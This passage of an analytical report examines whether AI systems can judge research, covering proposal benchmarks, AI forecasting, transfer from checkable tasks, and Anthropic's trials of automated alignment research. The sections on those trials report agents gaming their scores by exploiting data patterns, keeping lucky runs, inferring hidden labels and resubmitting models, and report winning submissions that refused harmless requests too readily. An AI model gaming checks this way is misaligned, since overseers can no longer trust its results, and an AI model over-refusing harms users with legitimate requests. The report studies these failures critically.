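An AI labeller found no newly invented method in 540 of the models' submissions. It found none in the human submissions either, so this isn't evidence that people were more original. *TasteVal* also gave everyone the problem to work on, whereas the foundation pays its reviewers in large part to choose the problem.

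### Proposals compared with later papers

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of how AI agents choose research problems. They gave agents the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They compared these with the papers that researchers in the same areas published between January and August 2026. A language model summarised each document's problem, motivation, approach and plan, and judged which parts of two summaries matched. Rare matches counted for more than common ones.

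The 2026 papers didn't match each other closely, so the benchmark uses their similarity to one another as the human level. The agents' proposals reached about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. They matched the human papers far more often on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches. Running up to 17 times as many agents didn't bring the proposals up to the human level.

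This tests whether models propose what researchers go on to do. A model may be better at recognising a good proposal than at writing one, as the best AI judge in the study by Chen and colleagues was. The models in *IdeaTaste* included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The human authors could also read papers from early 2026 while finishing their own, but the agents had no access to those papers.

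A more basic difficulty is that researchers choose what to pursue based on fashion and funding as well as merit, so a proposal that nobody pursued in 2026 might have been the best one available. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that matched no human paper got the lowest ratings, which suggests that they were mostly weak ideas. But the experts were rating expected success, and in the study by Si and colleagues, experts' ratings of proposals did little to predict how the projects turned out.

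Other delayed outcomes have similar problems. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, score AI judges against an index of the quality of published papers. Citations make up 29.5% of the index, journal prestige 15.3%, and the number of authors and of the countries they work in another 10.1%. Anyone can look up these facts years later, but an AI judge that learned to predict the index would learn, among other things, to prefer large international teams. Waiting gives the foundation a reliable test only if the later results measure what it cares about.

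### Forecasting world events

Forecasts of world events don't have this problem, because a well-written question defines exactly what counts as a yes. They also resemble strategy more than machine learning experiments do. A company deciding when to enter a market or a government deciding whether to stockpile a vaccine relies on estimates of what others will do.

AI forecasters improved quickly in 2026. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, were still ahead of the best models. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

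The most recent direct comparison comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which runs tournaments between AI forecasters and ten professionals whom it chooses for their records. In the spring 2026 tournament, the questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The AI systems had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. For a question that turns out yes, the score is

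100 × ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability)

so a negative score means that the AI team gave less weight to what actually happened. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best AI systems averaged −20.03. That is the score they would get by saying 57% where the professionals said 70% and were right. The average was −1.25 in spring 2026, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26 for the summer, which amounts to saying 69.8% instead of 70%. That is a tie for practical purposes. The best individuals are still human, since four of the ten professionals beat every single AI system, but nine of ten had done so in the spring.

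Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result from ForecastBench. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts. Many questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are very different from those decision-makers ask. The objections about teamwork and the age of the forecasts don't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where the professionals could confer and the human forecasts were new.

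Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price on ForecastBench's market questions, and none, including the superforecasters, did better by more than luck would explain. A high rank on those questions is therefore weak evidence of better judgment, because copying the price works as well as anyone's own judgment.

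de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives a reason to think that the progress is real. A forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, de Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. De Neufville has since come to think that human forecasters often use judgment as a substitute for research they have no time to do. An AI system can do that research. For one question, it read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files. If this is right, some tasks that look like matters of judgment are really matters of effort, and AI may become good at them sooner than the feedback argument suggests.

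But these forecasting questions also have definite answers, and most close within weeks or months. Developers can use each result to improve their systems, which is how good judgment develops according to the feedback argument. The experts in Tetlock's long study, who did no better than newspaper readers, were forecasting much further ahead. Nobody has yet shown that AI forecasters can forecast well that far ahead.

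AI forecasters also have a known weakness in predicting AI progress, the field that matters most for AI safety. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Earlier in the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One such surprise is weak evidence, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that past trends are a poor guide to AI progress for both people and models.

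### Choices that waiting cannot test

A decision usually requires more than the probability of an event. The foundation mainly wants to know whether its money would make a laboratory more likely to publish a major result by 2031, and whether the same money would do more good at another laboratory. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought AI had improved since then but was still behind the best people.

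Even a correct forecast of what will follow a decision can mislead people about the decision's effect. Good laboratories attract money, so "if this laboratory gets the grant, it will probably succeed" may be true even when the grant makes no difference. Measuring the grant's effect would require seeing the same laboratory both with and without it. The institute is trying this kind of comparison in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. This gives a true answer for every choice in the game, but it is not yet known how far skill in the game carries over to real decisions.

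Kanke's approach of running everything is the nearest equivalent in research, and it works because a small experiment costs a few dollars. A foundation could fund a few randomly chosen rejected proposals and compare their results with those of the proposals it selected. For five-year programmes, that would mean spending millions on projects its reviewers had advised against, and the foundation would need many such projects to learn much because luck has a large effect on each.

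Even a foundation willing to pay for the comparison would face a long wait. If it began recording a model's judgments of proposals in 2026, the first results would arrive in 2031, years after the developer had replaced that model. The foundation could instead test a new model on old proposals whose results are known, but the model's training data may include those results, so a correct answer might not reflect judgment. Restricting the test to models trained before the results came out avoids this problem but excludes the newest models, which the foundation would want to use.

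The foundation could also use an earlier result, such as whether the pilot study replicates. This test is useful, but it favours programmes that show results early over those that take four years.

Some forecasts are about outcomes that everyone is trying to avoid. Suppose one AI judge puts the chance that a new AI system causes a disaster at 1%, and another puts it at 0.1%. If nothing happens, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001. Until the first disaster, the judge with the lower estimate scores slightly better every time, even if the higher estimate is correct. If the true risk were 1% per deployment, the chance of 300 deployments without a disaster would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰), so it would take about that many for the record alone to make the 1% estimate look implausible. Developers release far fewer systems than that between one generation and the next, and a clean record with weaker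 systems may be weak evidence about a stronger one.

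## Whether training on checkable tasks improves judgment elsewhere

A foundation that waits five years to learn whether its AI judge picked good research proposals can't improve the judge very quickly. The judge's developer might instead train it on tasks where answers can be checked within seconds, such as mathematics and code, and hope that the skill carries over to proposals. The feedback argument assumes that little of the skill carries over. If much of it does, AI judges could become reliable on fuzzy tasks before anyone has good records of their mistakes on those tasks.

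### The case for expecting transfer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that models already generalised substantially from tasks that can be verified to tasks that can't (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). His one remaining fundamental doubt was about work such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. Patel objected that so much emphasis on verification suggested a lack of faith in generalisation, since people get better at both kinds of task. Amodei replied that he was almost sure of success because of generalisation. In the bad outcome he described, models do everything verifiable and many other tasks, but never quite cover the rest.

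Amodei compared today's reinforcement learning with early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text and did not generalise well to other writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and picked up abilities nobody had aimed for. It could, for example, continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, though not very well. Reinforcement learning started with mathematics competitions and has since spread to code and many other tasks, so Amodei expects broad skill to appear again.

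Training on checkable tasks can't cover as much as next-word prediction, which weakens the comparison between them. Every text supplies its own next word, so developers could extend next-word prediction to almost anything people write about. Adding more checkable tasks extends the training only to other checkable tasks. The model still gets no reward for picking the right five-year research programme, unless the reward comes from somebody's opinion.

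*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, mostly agrees with Amodei. It argues that models need verification for the tasks they train on but then often do well on other tasks too, though less well. It also argues that more work is verifiable than one might think if you count the parts of a task. A Mars mission, for instance, involves thousands of calculations that a program can check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls tasks that allow partial checks "semi-verifiable", and warns that bias and reward gaming matter more as evaluation relies more on learned judges. A program could check a research proposal's budget and sample size, but someone would still have to decide whether the project is worth doing.

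### Training on mathematics, testing on conversation

When developers move from training a model on mathematics to training it on conversation, they usually change both the questions it practises on and how they reward it. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately.

In RLVR, the reward for response y to question x is

r(x, y) = 1 if ans(y) matches a(x), and 0 otherwise

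where ans(y) is the final answer in the response and a(x) is the reference answer. A model that reaches the right number by a muddled argument gets 1, and a model that reasons well until a slip in the last line gets 0.

RLHF needs no reference answer. A reward model, r_φ, scores the whole response, and training tries to maximise

average of r_φ(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a reference model, normally the same model before this training. KL measures how far their probabilities for different responses have drifted apart, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that drift. The penalty discourages strange responses that the reward model happens to score highly. Yin and colleagues set β to zero in every run, so the runs differed only in their questions and rewards.

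They made copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and trained each copy on 5,000 questions. In the table, the mathematics score is the percentage of problems solved on the MATH500 test. The chat score, from AlpacaEval 2, is how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for the length of the answers.

| Training questions | Reward | Mathematics score | Chat score |
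|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Competition mathematics | Match with reference answer | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Competition mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Web questions, mostly scientific | Match with reference answer | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Web questions, mostly scientific | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Chat requests | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on either chat or mathematics improved performance on the other. Chat training raised the mathematics score almost as much as mathematics training did, although only 4.4% of the chat requests were about mathematics or statistics. Mathematics training with an automatic check raised the chat score by 25.6 points, which is 45% of the gain from chat training. On another chat test, Arena-Hard, it produced 71% of the gain from chat training.

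Some of that gain probably came from learning to finish answers, which helps a model win more comparisons on any subject. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the starting model's answers hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training. The mathematics-trained model's chat score also levelled off early. It had reached 27.2 a third of the way through training and gained less than three points after that, while the chat-trained model went from 42.4 to 61.2.

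Yin and colleagues also tried Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant. Mathematics training raised its chat score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training raised it to 35.1. But mathematics training also raised its mathematics score by only about three points, so there wasn't much new skill to carry over to chat.

Training on many more checkable questions made little difference. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained on 46 times as many web questions with reference answers, had a chat score of 30.3. This counts against Amodei's expectation that broader training will bring broader skill, although a result from a 4-billion-parameter model may not hold for the largest ones.

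Changing only the reward had a small effect when the questions weren't conversational. The reward model added 4.4 points to the chat score on mathematics questions and 12.7 on web questions. The full gain required both a reward for good conversation and conversational requests.

### What the chat scores leave open

The foundation can draw only limited conclusions from this. Chat quality is fuzzy but fairly easy to supervise, so developers can collect enough preferences to build a good reward model. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that this approach fails for expert writing, because non-experts' preferences can't certify expert quality. Nobody has a good reward model for five-year research programmes either, so the foundation's developer couldn't copy the training that worked best for chat and would have to rely on whatever carried over from checkable tasks.

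An AI judge also produced the chat scores. When Yin and colleagues replaced it with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained model's score fell from 61.2 to 21.9 and the mathematics-trained model's from 29.9 to 8.9. The order stayed the same, but the gap shrank from 31 points to 13. The reward model and the AI judges may share some biases. Length and formatting are the obvious candidates, but correcting for them on Arena-Hard left the chat-trained model's lead almost unchanged. A comparison by human raters would be more convincing.

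Finally, the experiment measured how well models answer, but the worry is how well they judge. A model can be better at one than the other. For example, the model that wrote the research proposals computer scientists liked best was an average judge of such proposals.

### Training judges on known verdicts

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge answers rather than write them. They needed pairs of answers where they already knew the better one. For 5,000 mathematics problems, they paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. For 17,000 chat requests, they had a model distort the request and answer the distorted version, producing a bad answer to the original. The judge reasoned in writing before choosing, and got a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one.

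They then tested the judges on pairs with an objectively correct answer and on pairs that people had voted on at Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers.

| Judge | Correct answers, before training | After | Preferred answers, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 54.7% | 59.2% | 56.4% | 60.3% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 65.7% | 72.9% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

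The larger judge gained 7.2 points on correctness and 0.4 on preferences, and the 0.4 could easily be chance. This fits the worry that AI evaluators become reliable only where human oversight is least needed. But the smaller judge improved almost equally on both.

The larger judge may have had little room to improve. No judge in the comparison matched users' votes more than 68.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which is nearly ten times as large, matched them 68.0% of the time, although it scored 76.5% on correctness. If the votes are inconsistent enough, 68% may be close to the best any judge can do, which would make this result as hard to interpret as the flat trend on MT-Bench.

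J1 is also not a clean test of transfer, because most of its training pairs came from chat. These pairs mainly taught the judge to notice when an answer had missed the point of the request, which is very different from learning what people like. Whitehouse and colleagues describe J1 as a generalist judge, and it beat DeepSeek-R1 at judging difficult chat and safety questions on another benchmark.

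The judges' methods are a reason for caution. During training they learned to list criteria, write their own answer to the question, and compare the candidates with it. This works very well for marking mathematics, but it may not help much with research proposals, because a judge can't work out the right research programme beforehand. It could even do harm if the judge marked down good proposals for differing from its own idea.

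Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained a large model using a method meant to carry gains on checkable tasks over to judgment of open-ended ones. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how the model judges its own answers to open-ended requests by comparing them in pairs against a set of rubrics. Moonshot first trained this judge, which it calls the critic, on preference data, then kept updating it with the results as the model practised checkable tasks. The company's announcement on the Kimi website presents this as a way to use verifiable rewards to better estimate non-verifiable ones.

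Training a critic on checkable tasks could improve its judgment elsewhere. If the critic favors confident solutions, and automatic checks keep showing that many of them are wrong, it might learn to give less weight to confidence in general, including in essays. But it might learn this only for mathematics. Moonshot credits the whole method with improvements in creative writing and several other areas. Showing that the checkable tasks were responsible would require comparing the critic with one that never received updates from them, and Moonshot's description of the method doesn't include that comparison.

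### Training on research results

A fuzzy judgment becomes checkable once the results are known, and a developer with enough past results can train a model on them directly. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) does this using public leaderboards, which list how well published methods scored on a benchmark. Each of its 11,488 items gives a research goal and descriptions of two methods, with the results removed, and the model has to predict which method scored higher.

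Most of the pairs were used for training, and all of those came from research on language processing. The trained models were then tested on other pairs from the same field, pairs from other fields such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, and a separate test set built by another team. A model got a pair right only if it chose the better method whichever method was listed first.

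| Model | Own field (869 pairs) | Other fields (705 pairs) | Other team's test (1,750 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training, with reasoning | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B trained to answer directly | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B trained to reason first | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 61.1% | 46.0% | Not reported |

In their own field, both trained models beat GPT-5 by at least ten points, although GPT-5 is generally far more capable. This fits the feedback argument well, because a small model got much better at predicting which method will work, which looks like a matter of taste, by training on about ten thousand examples with known results. However, the test was fairly close to the training. The methods were new to the model, but many of the leaderboards weren't, so it could have learned what kind of method tends to win on each.

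In other fields, the trained models were only about as good as GPT-5. Their accuracy dropped partly because the test was harder, since Mule and colleagues included pairs with nearly equal scores, which they had left out of the first test. Between the two tests, accuracy fell by 15 points for GPT-5 and by 31 points for the model trained to answer directly.

The figures for other fields are also easy to misread. Someone who guesses afresh each time the order changes will be right both times on 25% of pairs, so 49.1% looks like real skill. But someone who knows nothing and always sticks to the same choice will be right on 50%. In their own field, the trained models stuck to their choice on more than 85% of pairs. If they were equally consistent in other fields, the best model was right on at most

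0.491 / 0.85 ≈ 0.58

of the pairs on which it gave a consistent verdict, not much better than a coin toss. If it was less consistent there, its verdicts were more accurate than that when it did stick to them. Much of the training's benefit in other fields may therefore have been that the model stopped favouring whichever method came first or second.

The other team's test gives better evidence of transfer because it shares no ideas with the training data, and a score of 67.5% is well above what consistency alone could produce. That team's own system, based on GPT-4.1 with access to the literature, scored 51.4%.

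The skill that carried over was predicting benchmark scores. The foundation wants to know which programme is worth funding for five years, and one method can score higher than another even if neither was worth developing. Leaderboards also mostly record methods that worked well enough to publish, so a model trained on them gets very few examples of the failures a funder needs to avoid.

The models' explanations didn't help much either. The model with the best results outside its own field wrote less and less reasoning during training and often relied on superficial claims. For example, it might prefer a method for being more recent when neither description gave a date. A foundation using this model could not check a verdict by reading the reasons for it.

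### Anthropic's year of work on fuzzy tasks

Leike's report that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 carries some weight because Anthropic has much larger models and more money than these researchers. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike admits the team doesn't really know why. The best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic has labels (known verdicts to train or test on) don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques don't help.

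Some of the figures from Whitehouse and colleagues fit this guess. They also tested a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's examples to reason at length. It was 5.4 points better than the ordinary version at identifying correct answers but only 0.2 points better at predicting people's preferences. However, Claude Fable 5 agreed with AI safety researchers about research proposals more often when it reasoned for longer, but the test was small, so luck could explain part of the rise.

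If Leike's guess is right, we can learn less from Anthropic's failure than it seems. People can label thousands of examples only when each takes a few minutes, and on such tasks a quick impression may be about as good as a long analysis. Careful reasoning should help most with questions like which research programme to fund, but those have hardly any labels. Techniques that failed on the labelled tasks might work on these questions, but with so few labels it would be hard to tell.

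Models have improved since then. On the four research tasks in *TasteVal* that hid the score, Claude Opus 5.0 was about nine times as efficient as Claude Opus 4.5. That is encouraging, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of the improvement came from training on checkable tasks, from training on research itself, or from a generally better model. Leike suggests making training data specifically for research taste, which would be sensible if transfer from other tasks turns out to be weak.

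### When to trust a training proxy

All these experiments use a training proxy, an easier-to-supervise task that stands in for the one that matters. A developer can trust a proxy if experience shows how much of the skill carries over, or if they can score the true task and see whether the model got better at it. Without either, the developer knows only that the model improved at the proxy.

So far, scores on the proxy have poorly predicted performance on other tasks. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, two models whose mathematics scores differed by less than a point differed by 31 points in chat. The model that Mule and colleagues trained to answer directly did best in its own field but not on either outside test.

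Liu and colleagues found the same problem when they trained judges to copy a stronger reference judge. Some reasoned before scoring and others didn't. After training, both kinds agreed with the reference judge to a fairly similar degree, so a developer might have chosen the cheaper kind, which didn't reason. But when Liu and colleagues used those judges to train other models, the models' scores from the judge that trained them kept rising while their scores from the reference judge began to fall.

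Scoring the true task would reveal this kind of failure if the scorer can't be fooled. Models trained with the reasoning judges scored very well with the reference judge, including the model that refused requests under invented policies. A developer who looked only at those scores would have concluded that the training had worked.

Developers don't always have a trusted score to compare a judge's scores with. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge for Indian languages that its developers had tested against labels from other models but not against people's preferences. After training with this judge, the model put its short answers in full sentences, typically adding 9 to 17 tokens. The developers would have to ask users whether they like the longer answers.

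It may help to build the proxy out of the fuzzy task. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) does this with a game in which models write summaries or stories and then vote on which player is the spy. A program has a record of who the spy is, so it can check the votes and supply a reward. This method gave the best results of those compared on summaries, creative writing and mathematics. A game about writing is probably a better proxy for writing than algebra is, but someone still has to show that the training produces better stories. People could compare the stories to test this, but the equivalent test for research programmes takes years.

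The foundation's archive of 200 programmes with known results is too small to train a judge on, but a developer could divide it into 100 pairs and test how often a judge picks the programme that did better. The margin of error would be about ten percentage points, small enough to detect a large improvement.

The test can mislead when the developer tries many proxies. Suppose it trains 20 judges on 20 different proxies, and none chooses programmes better than a coin toss. On average, the best of the 20 will still score about 59% on the 100 pairs by luck. The developer would probably keep that judge and report that its proxy works. A second set of pairs would expose the mistake, but the foundation has no second archive, and splitting the first would make both tests less precise.

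A proxy that passes a fair test today may also stop working as models improve. A reader commenting on Leike's post gives a reason to expect this. People write up their proofs so that others can follow them, and a model that learns from those write-ups sees many checkable results paired with good explanations. As models move into work that no person has done, they will have fewer such examples, and their judgment will depend more on preference data. Leike has a related concern that once people can no longer follow what models are doing, improving a model would feel like chasing a higher score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

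## Trials of automated alignment research

Leike worries about a situation in which people can no longer follow what models are doing. Researchers can simulate this by using a weak model in place of the people. In weak-to-strong supervision, a small model (the teacher) labels examples, often wrongly, and a larger model (the student) learns from those labels. The aim is for the student to perform much better than its teacher.

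In April 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had made rapid progress on this problem with little human help. In August it reported a second trial, in which agents trained models to be less deceptive, less sycophantic and harder to misuse. In both trials the agents could submit an idea, get a score and try again. Agents that worked on open-ended research questions without such a score did much worse.

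### A weak teacher and a strong student

Both the agents and the researchers in the first trial tried to raise a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that learns from the teacher and gets 64.6% right has recovered 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, for a PGR of 0.23. A student that gets 79.4% right has a PGR of 0.97.

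The accuracies in this example are invented, but the two PGRs are the trial's main results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a task in which the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers was preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could run experiments and share findings and code, then reached 0.97 in five days. Together, the copies worked for 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

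The agents worked far more hours than two people can in a week, and the people were tuning old methods instead of looking for new ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show what good researchers would achieve with the same effort, though they could score only slightly higher than 0.97 on this test.

A program compared the predictions an agent submitted with the correct labels, which it held on a remote server, and returned a PGR, so nobody had to judge the agent's idea. The labels recorded preferences, which are fuzzy, but once someone has collected them, a program can do the scoring.

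The agents also tried to raise the score in ways unrelated to the research problem. They found patterns in the data that revealed the answers, kept the luckiest of many repeated runs, and used the server's replies to work out some of the hidden labels. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the system. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team detected and disqualified entries that used such tricks.

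The agents found mathematics and code easier to game than chat preferences because they could get the answers without the teacher's labels, for example by running the code. Wen and colleagues therefore used the chat task for the main search. The shortcuts in mathematics and code also worked on the harder questions that the team had set aside to test generalization. A good score there did not prove that a method was sound, so someone had to check how it worked.

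### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The agents scored 0.97 on a test they could submit to as often as they liked, so results on new tasks are better evidence of how well their methods work. The team applied two of the agents' methods from the chat task to mathematics and code, changing only their settings. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

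The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The method raised the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it scored 0.78 in the original search, where another method scored 0.93. They suspect they failed to get useful signals from the larger model, since they tried only the simplest way of asking for its preferences. They may be right, but they tested only one method, and the trial gives no evidence yet that the agents' discoveries help at production scale.

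A method that raises the score may still be unsuitable for a real product. Wen and colleagues point out that a developer also has to ask whether the method uses hardware efficiently and fits the company's existing systems, which are both less clearly defined than PGR.

### Can many attempts replace taste?

Anthropic suggests that agents may not need much research taste if they can try a huge number of ideas cheaply. The main bottleneck would then be evaluation, because someone has to check that the experiments and their scores can be trusted.

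Some of the trial's details support this. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents made much slower progress. Many ideas that sounded principled didn't work, and agents wasted computing time on them. The agents did better when they started with a vague direction and could run small experiments before committing to an idea. This resembles the finding that experts overrated AI-written research ideas until somebody carried them out, although in this trial that took hours instead of months.

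People still influenced the choice of ideas by giving each agent a different starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they reached almost three times the human baseline.

The foundation can't try out five-year research programmes cheaply or score them with software. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because it might help in such cases. If agents found a method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train an AI evaluator on fuzzy tasks, with people as the weak teachers. Without an answer key, though, nobody could calculate a PGR to check whether the evaluator had surpassed its teachers.

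### Ten alignment failures

The second trial tested agents on a wider range of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods for training a small model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each method could use one chip for about half an hour.

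Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method had closed. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. For example, a method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score

(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.40

while an ordinary average would give it 0.57. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, so an agent couldn't win by doing well on only the easiest one.

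The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Using several benchmarks turned out to be important, because a higher score on one can be weak evidence of progress on the problem it is supposed to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe a run in which the agents tried to make a model ignore malicious instructions hidden in its data, but had only one benchmark to improve. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that measured the same failure, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model got worse.

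The trial also checked whether training had damaged the models' general abilities. Anthropic says in its summary that the fixes didn't degrade capabilities, but in the detailed results, scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods passed the check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops could be chance, but it is hard to explain all ten that way.

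### Which scores came from AI judges

In the first trial a program compared predictions with labels. The scoring in the second trial was more mixed.

| Question | Who or what answered it |
|---|---|
| Did the model misbehave less on the benchmarks? | Fixed rules for some benchmarks, AI judges for others |
| Did it keep its general abilities? | Automatic checks of answers in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following |
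| Did it behave better in new conversations? | Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both ran the conversations and scored them |
| Did the agents follow the rules? | Claude models, which read the code beforehand and the agents' records afterwards |
| Were these the right failures and benchmarks? | The researchers |

The blog version of the study says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper says more cautiously that benchmarks or evaluations fixed in advance decide it. The paper's wording is more accurate because some of the benchmarks rely on an AI judge to assess free-form answers, and an AI judge is also fallible.

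The new conversations were audits like those Leike describes, in which an AI auditor tries to provoke misconduct and an AI judge scores it. The team ran them with the tool Petri for one to five turns, and the judge scored the worst thing the model did from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and length of conversation. This is useful evidence because the team did not use these audits to choose the methods. But the agents, the auditor and the judge were all versions of Claude, so they may share blind spots. To find out, people would have to rate a sample of the same conversations.

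For the two failures that the team examined more closely, most of the improvement in the audits came from reaching the middle of the agents' leaderboard. For deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. The difference between the two methods could easily be chance. The pattern is uncertain because the team tested only four methods per failure, but a higher place near the top of the leaderboard may not have meant a safer model.

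In longer runs on larger models, the agents optimised the audit scores directly. Twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model to improve on ten safety measures at once. Their highest-scoring submission got 48.0, but it failed the team's rules because the model refused harmless requests too readily. The best submission that passed scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 refused too much.

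The rule against excessive refusal worked because the researchers had expected this shortcut. An AI judge applied this rule too, using the same conversations. So AI judges can check each other to some extent, but someone has to know what they should check for.

As far as the monitors could tell, cheating was less of a problem than in the first trial. They found attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from these attempts.

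### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method, which the team then carried out and scored. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

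Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers couldn't see a score and revise their ideas. This was a severe handicap because an idea that failed on one benchmark got zero, even if a small change would have fixed it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero.

Luck also inflated the agents' result, because it was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods each had a measurement error of about three points, the highest-scoring one would look about eight points better than it was.

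The most quoted figures overstate the agents' advantage over human researchers because they compare the winners of the agents' searches with the average human idea. For deception, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' ideas averaged 20%. Anthropic says that Claude's best method for deception did 20% better than the best human one. Depending on whether that means 20 percentage points or a fifth more, the best human idea closed between about 62% and 71% of the gap, without any feedback.

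A fairer test would let the researchers see their scores and revise, or would compare the researchers' ideas with the agents' first attempts. The agents would probably still be much cheaper. They cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips, while the researchers earned $150.

The team then gave 30 new groups of agents a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers, which seems right for this kind of task. But the agents without a human idea had read a survey of published research, and they mostly improved on known techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, a published approach.

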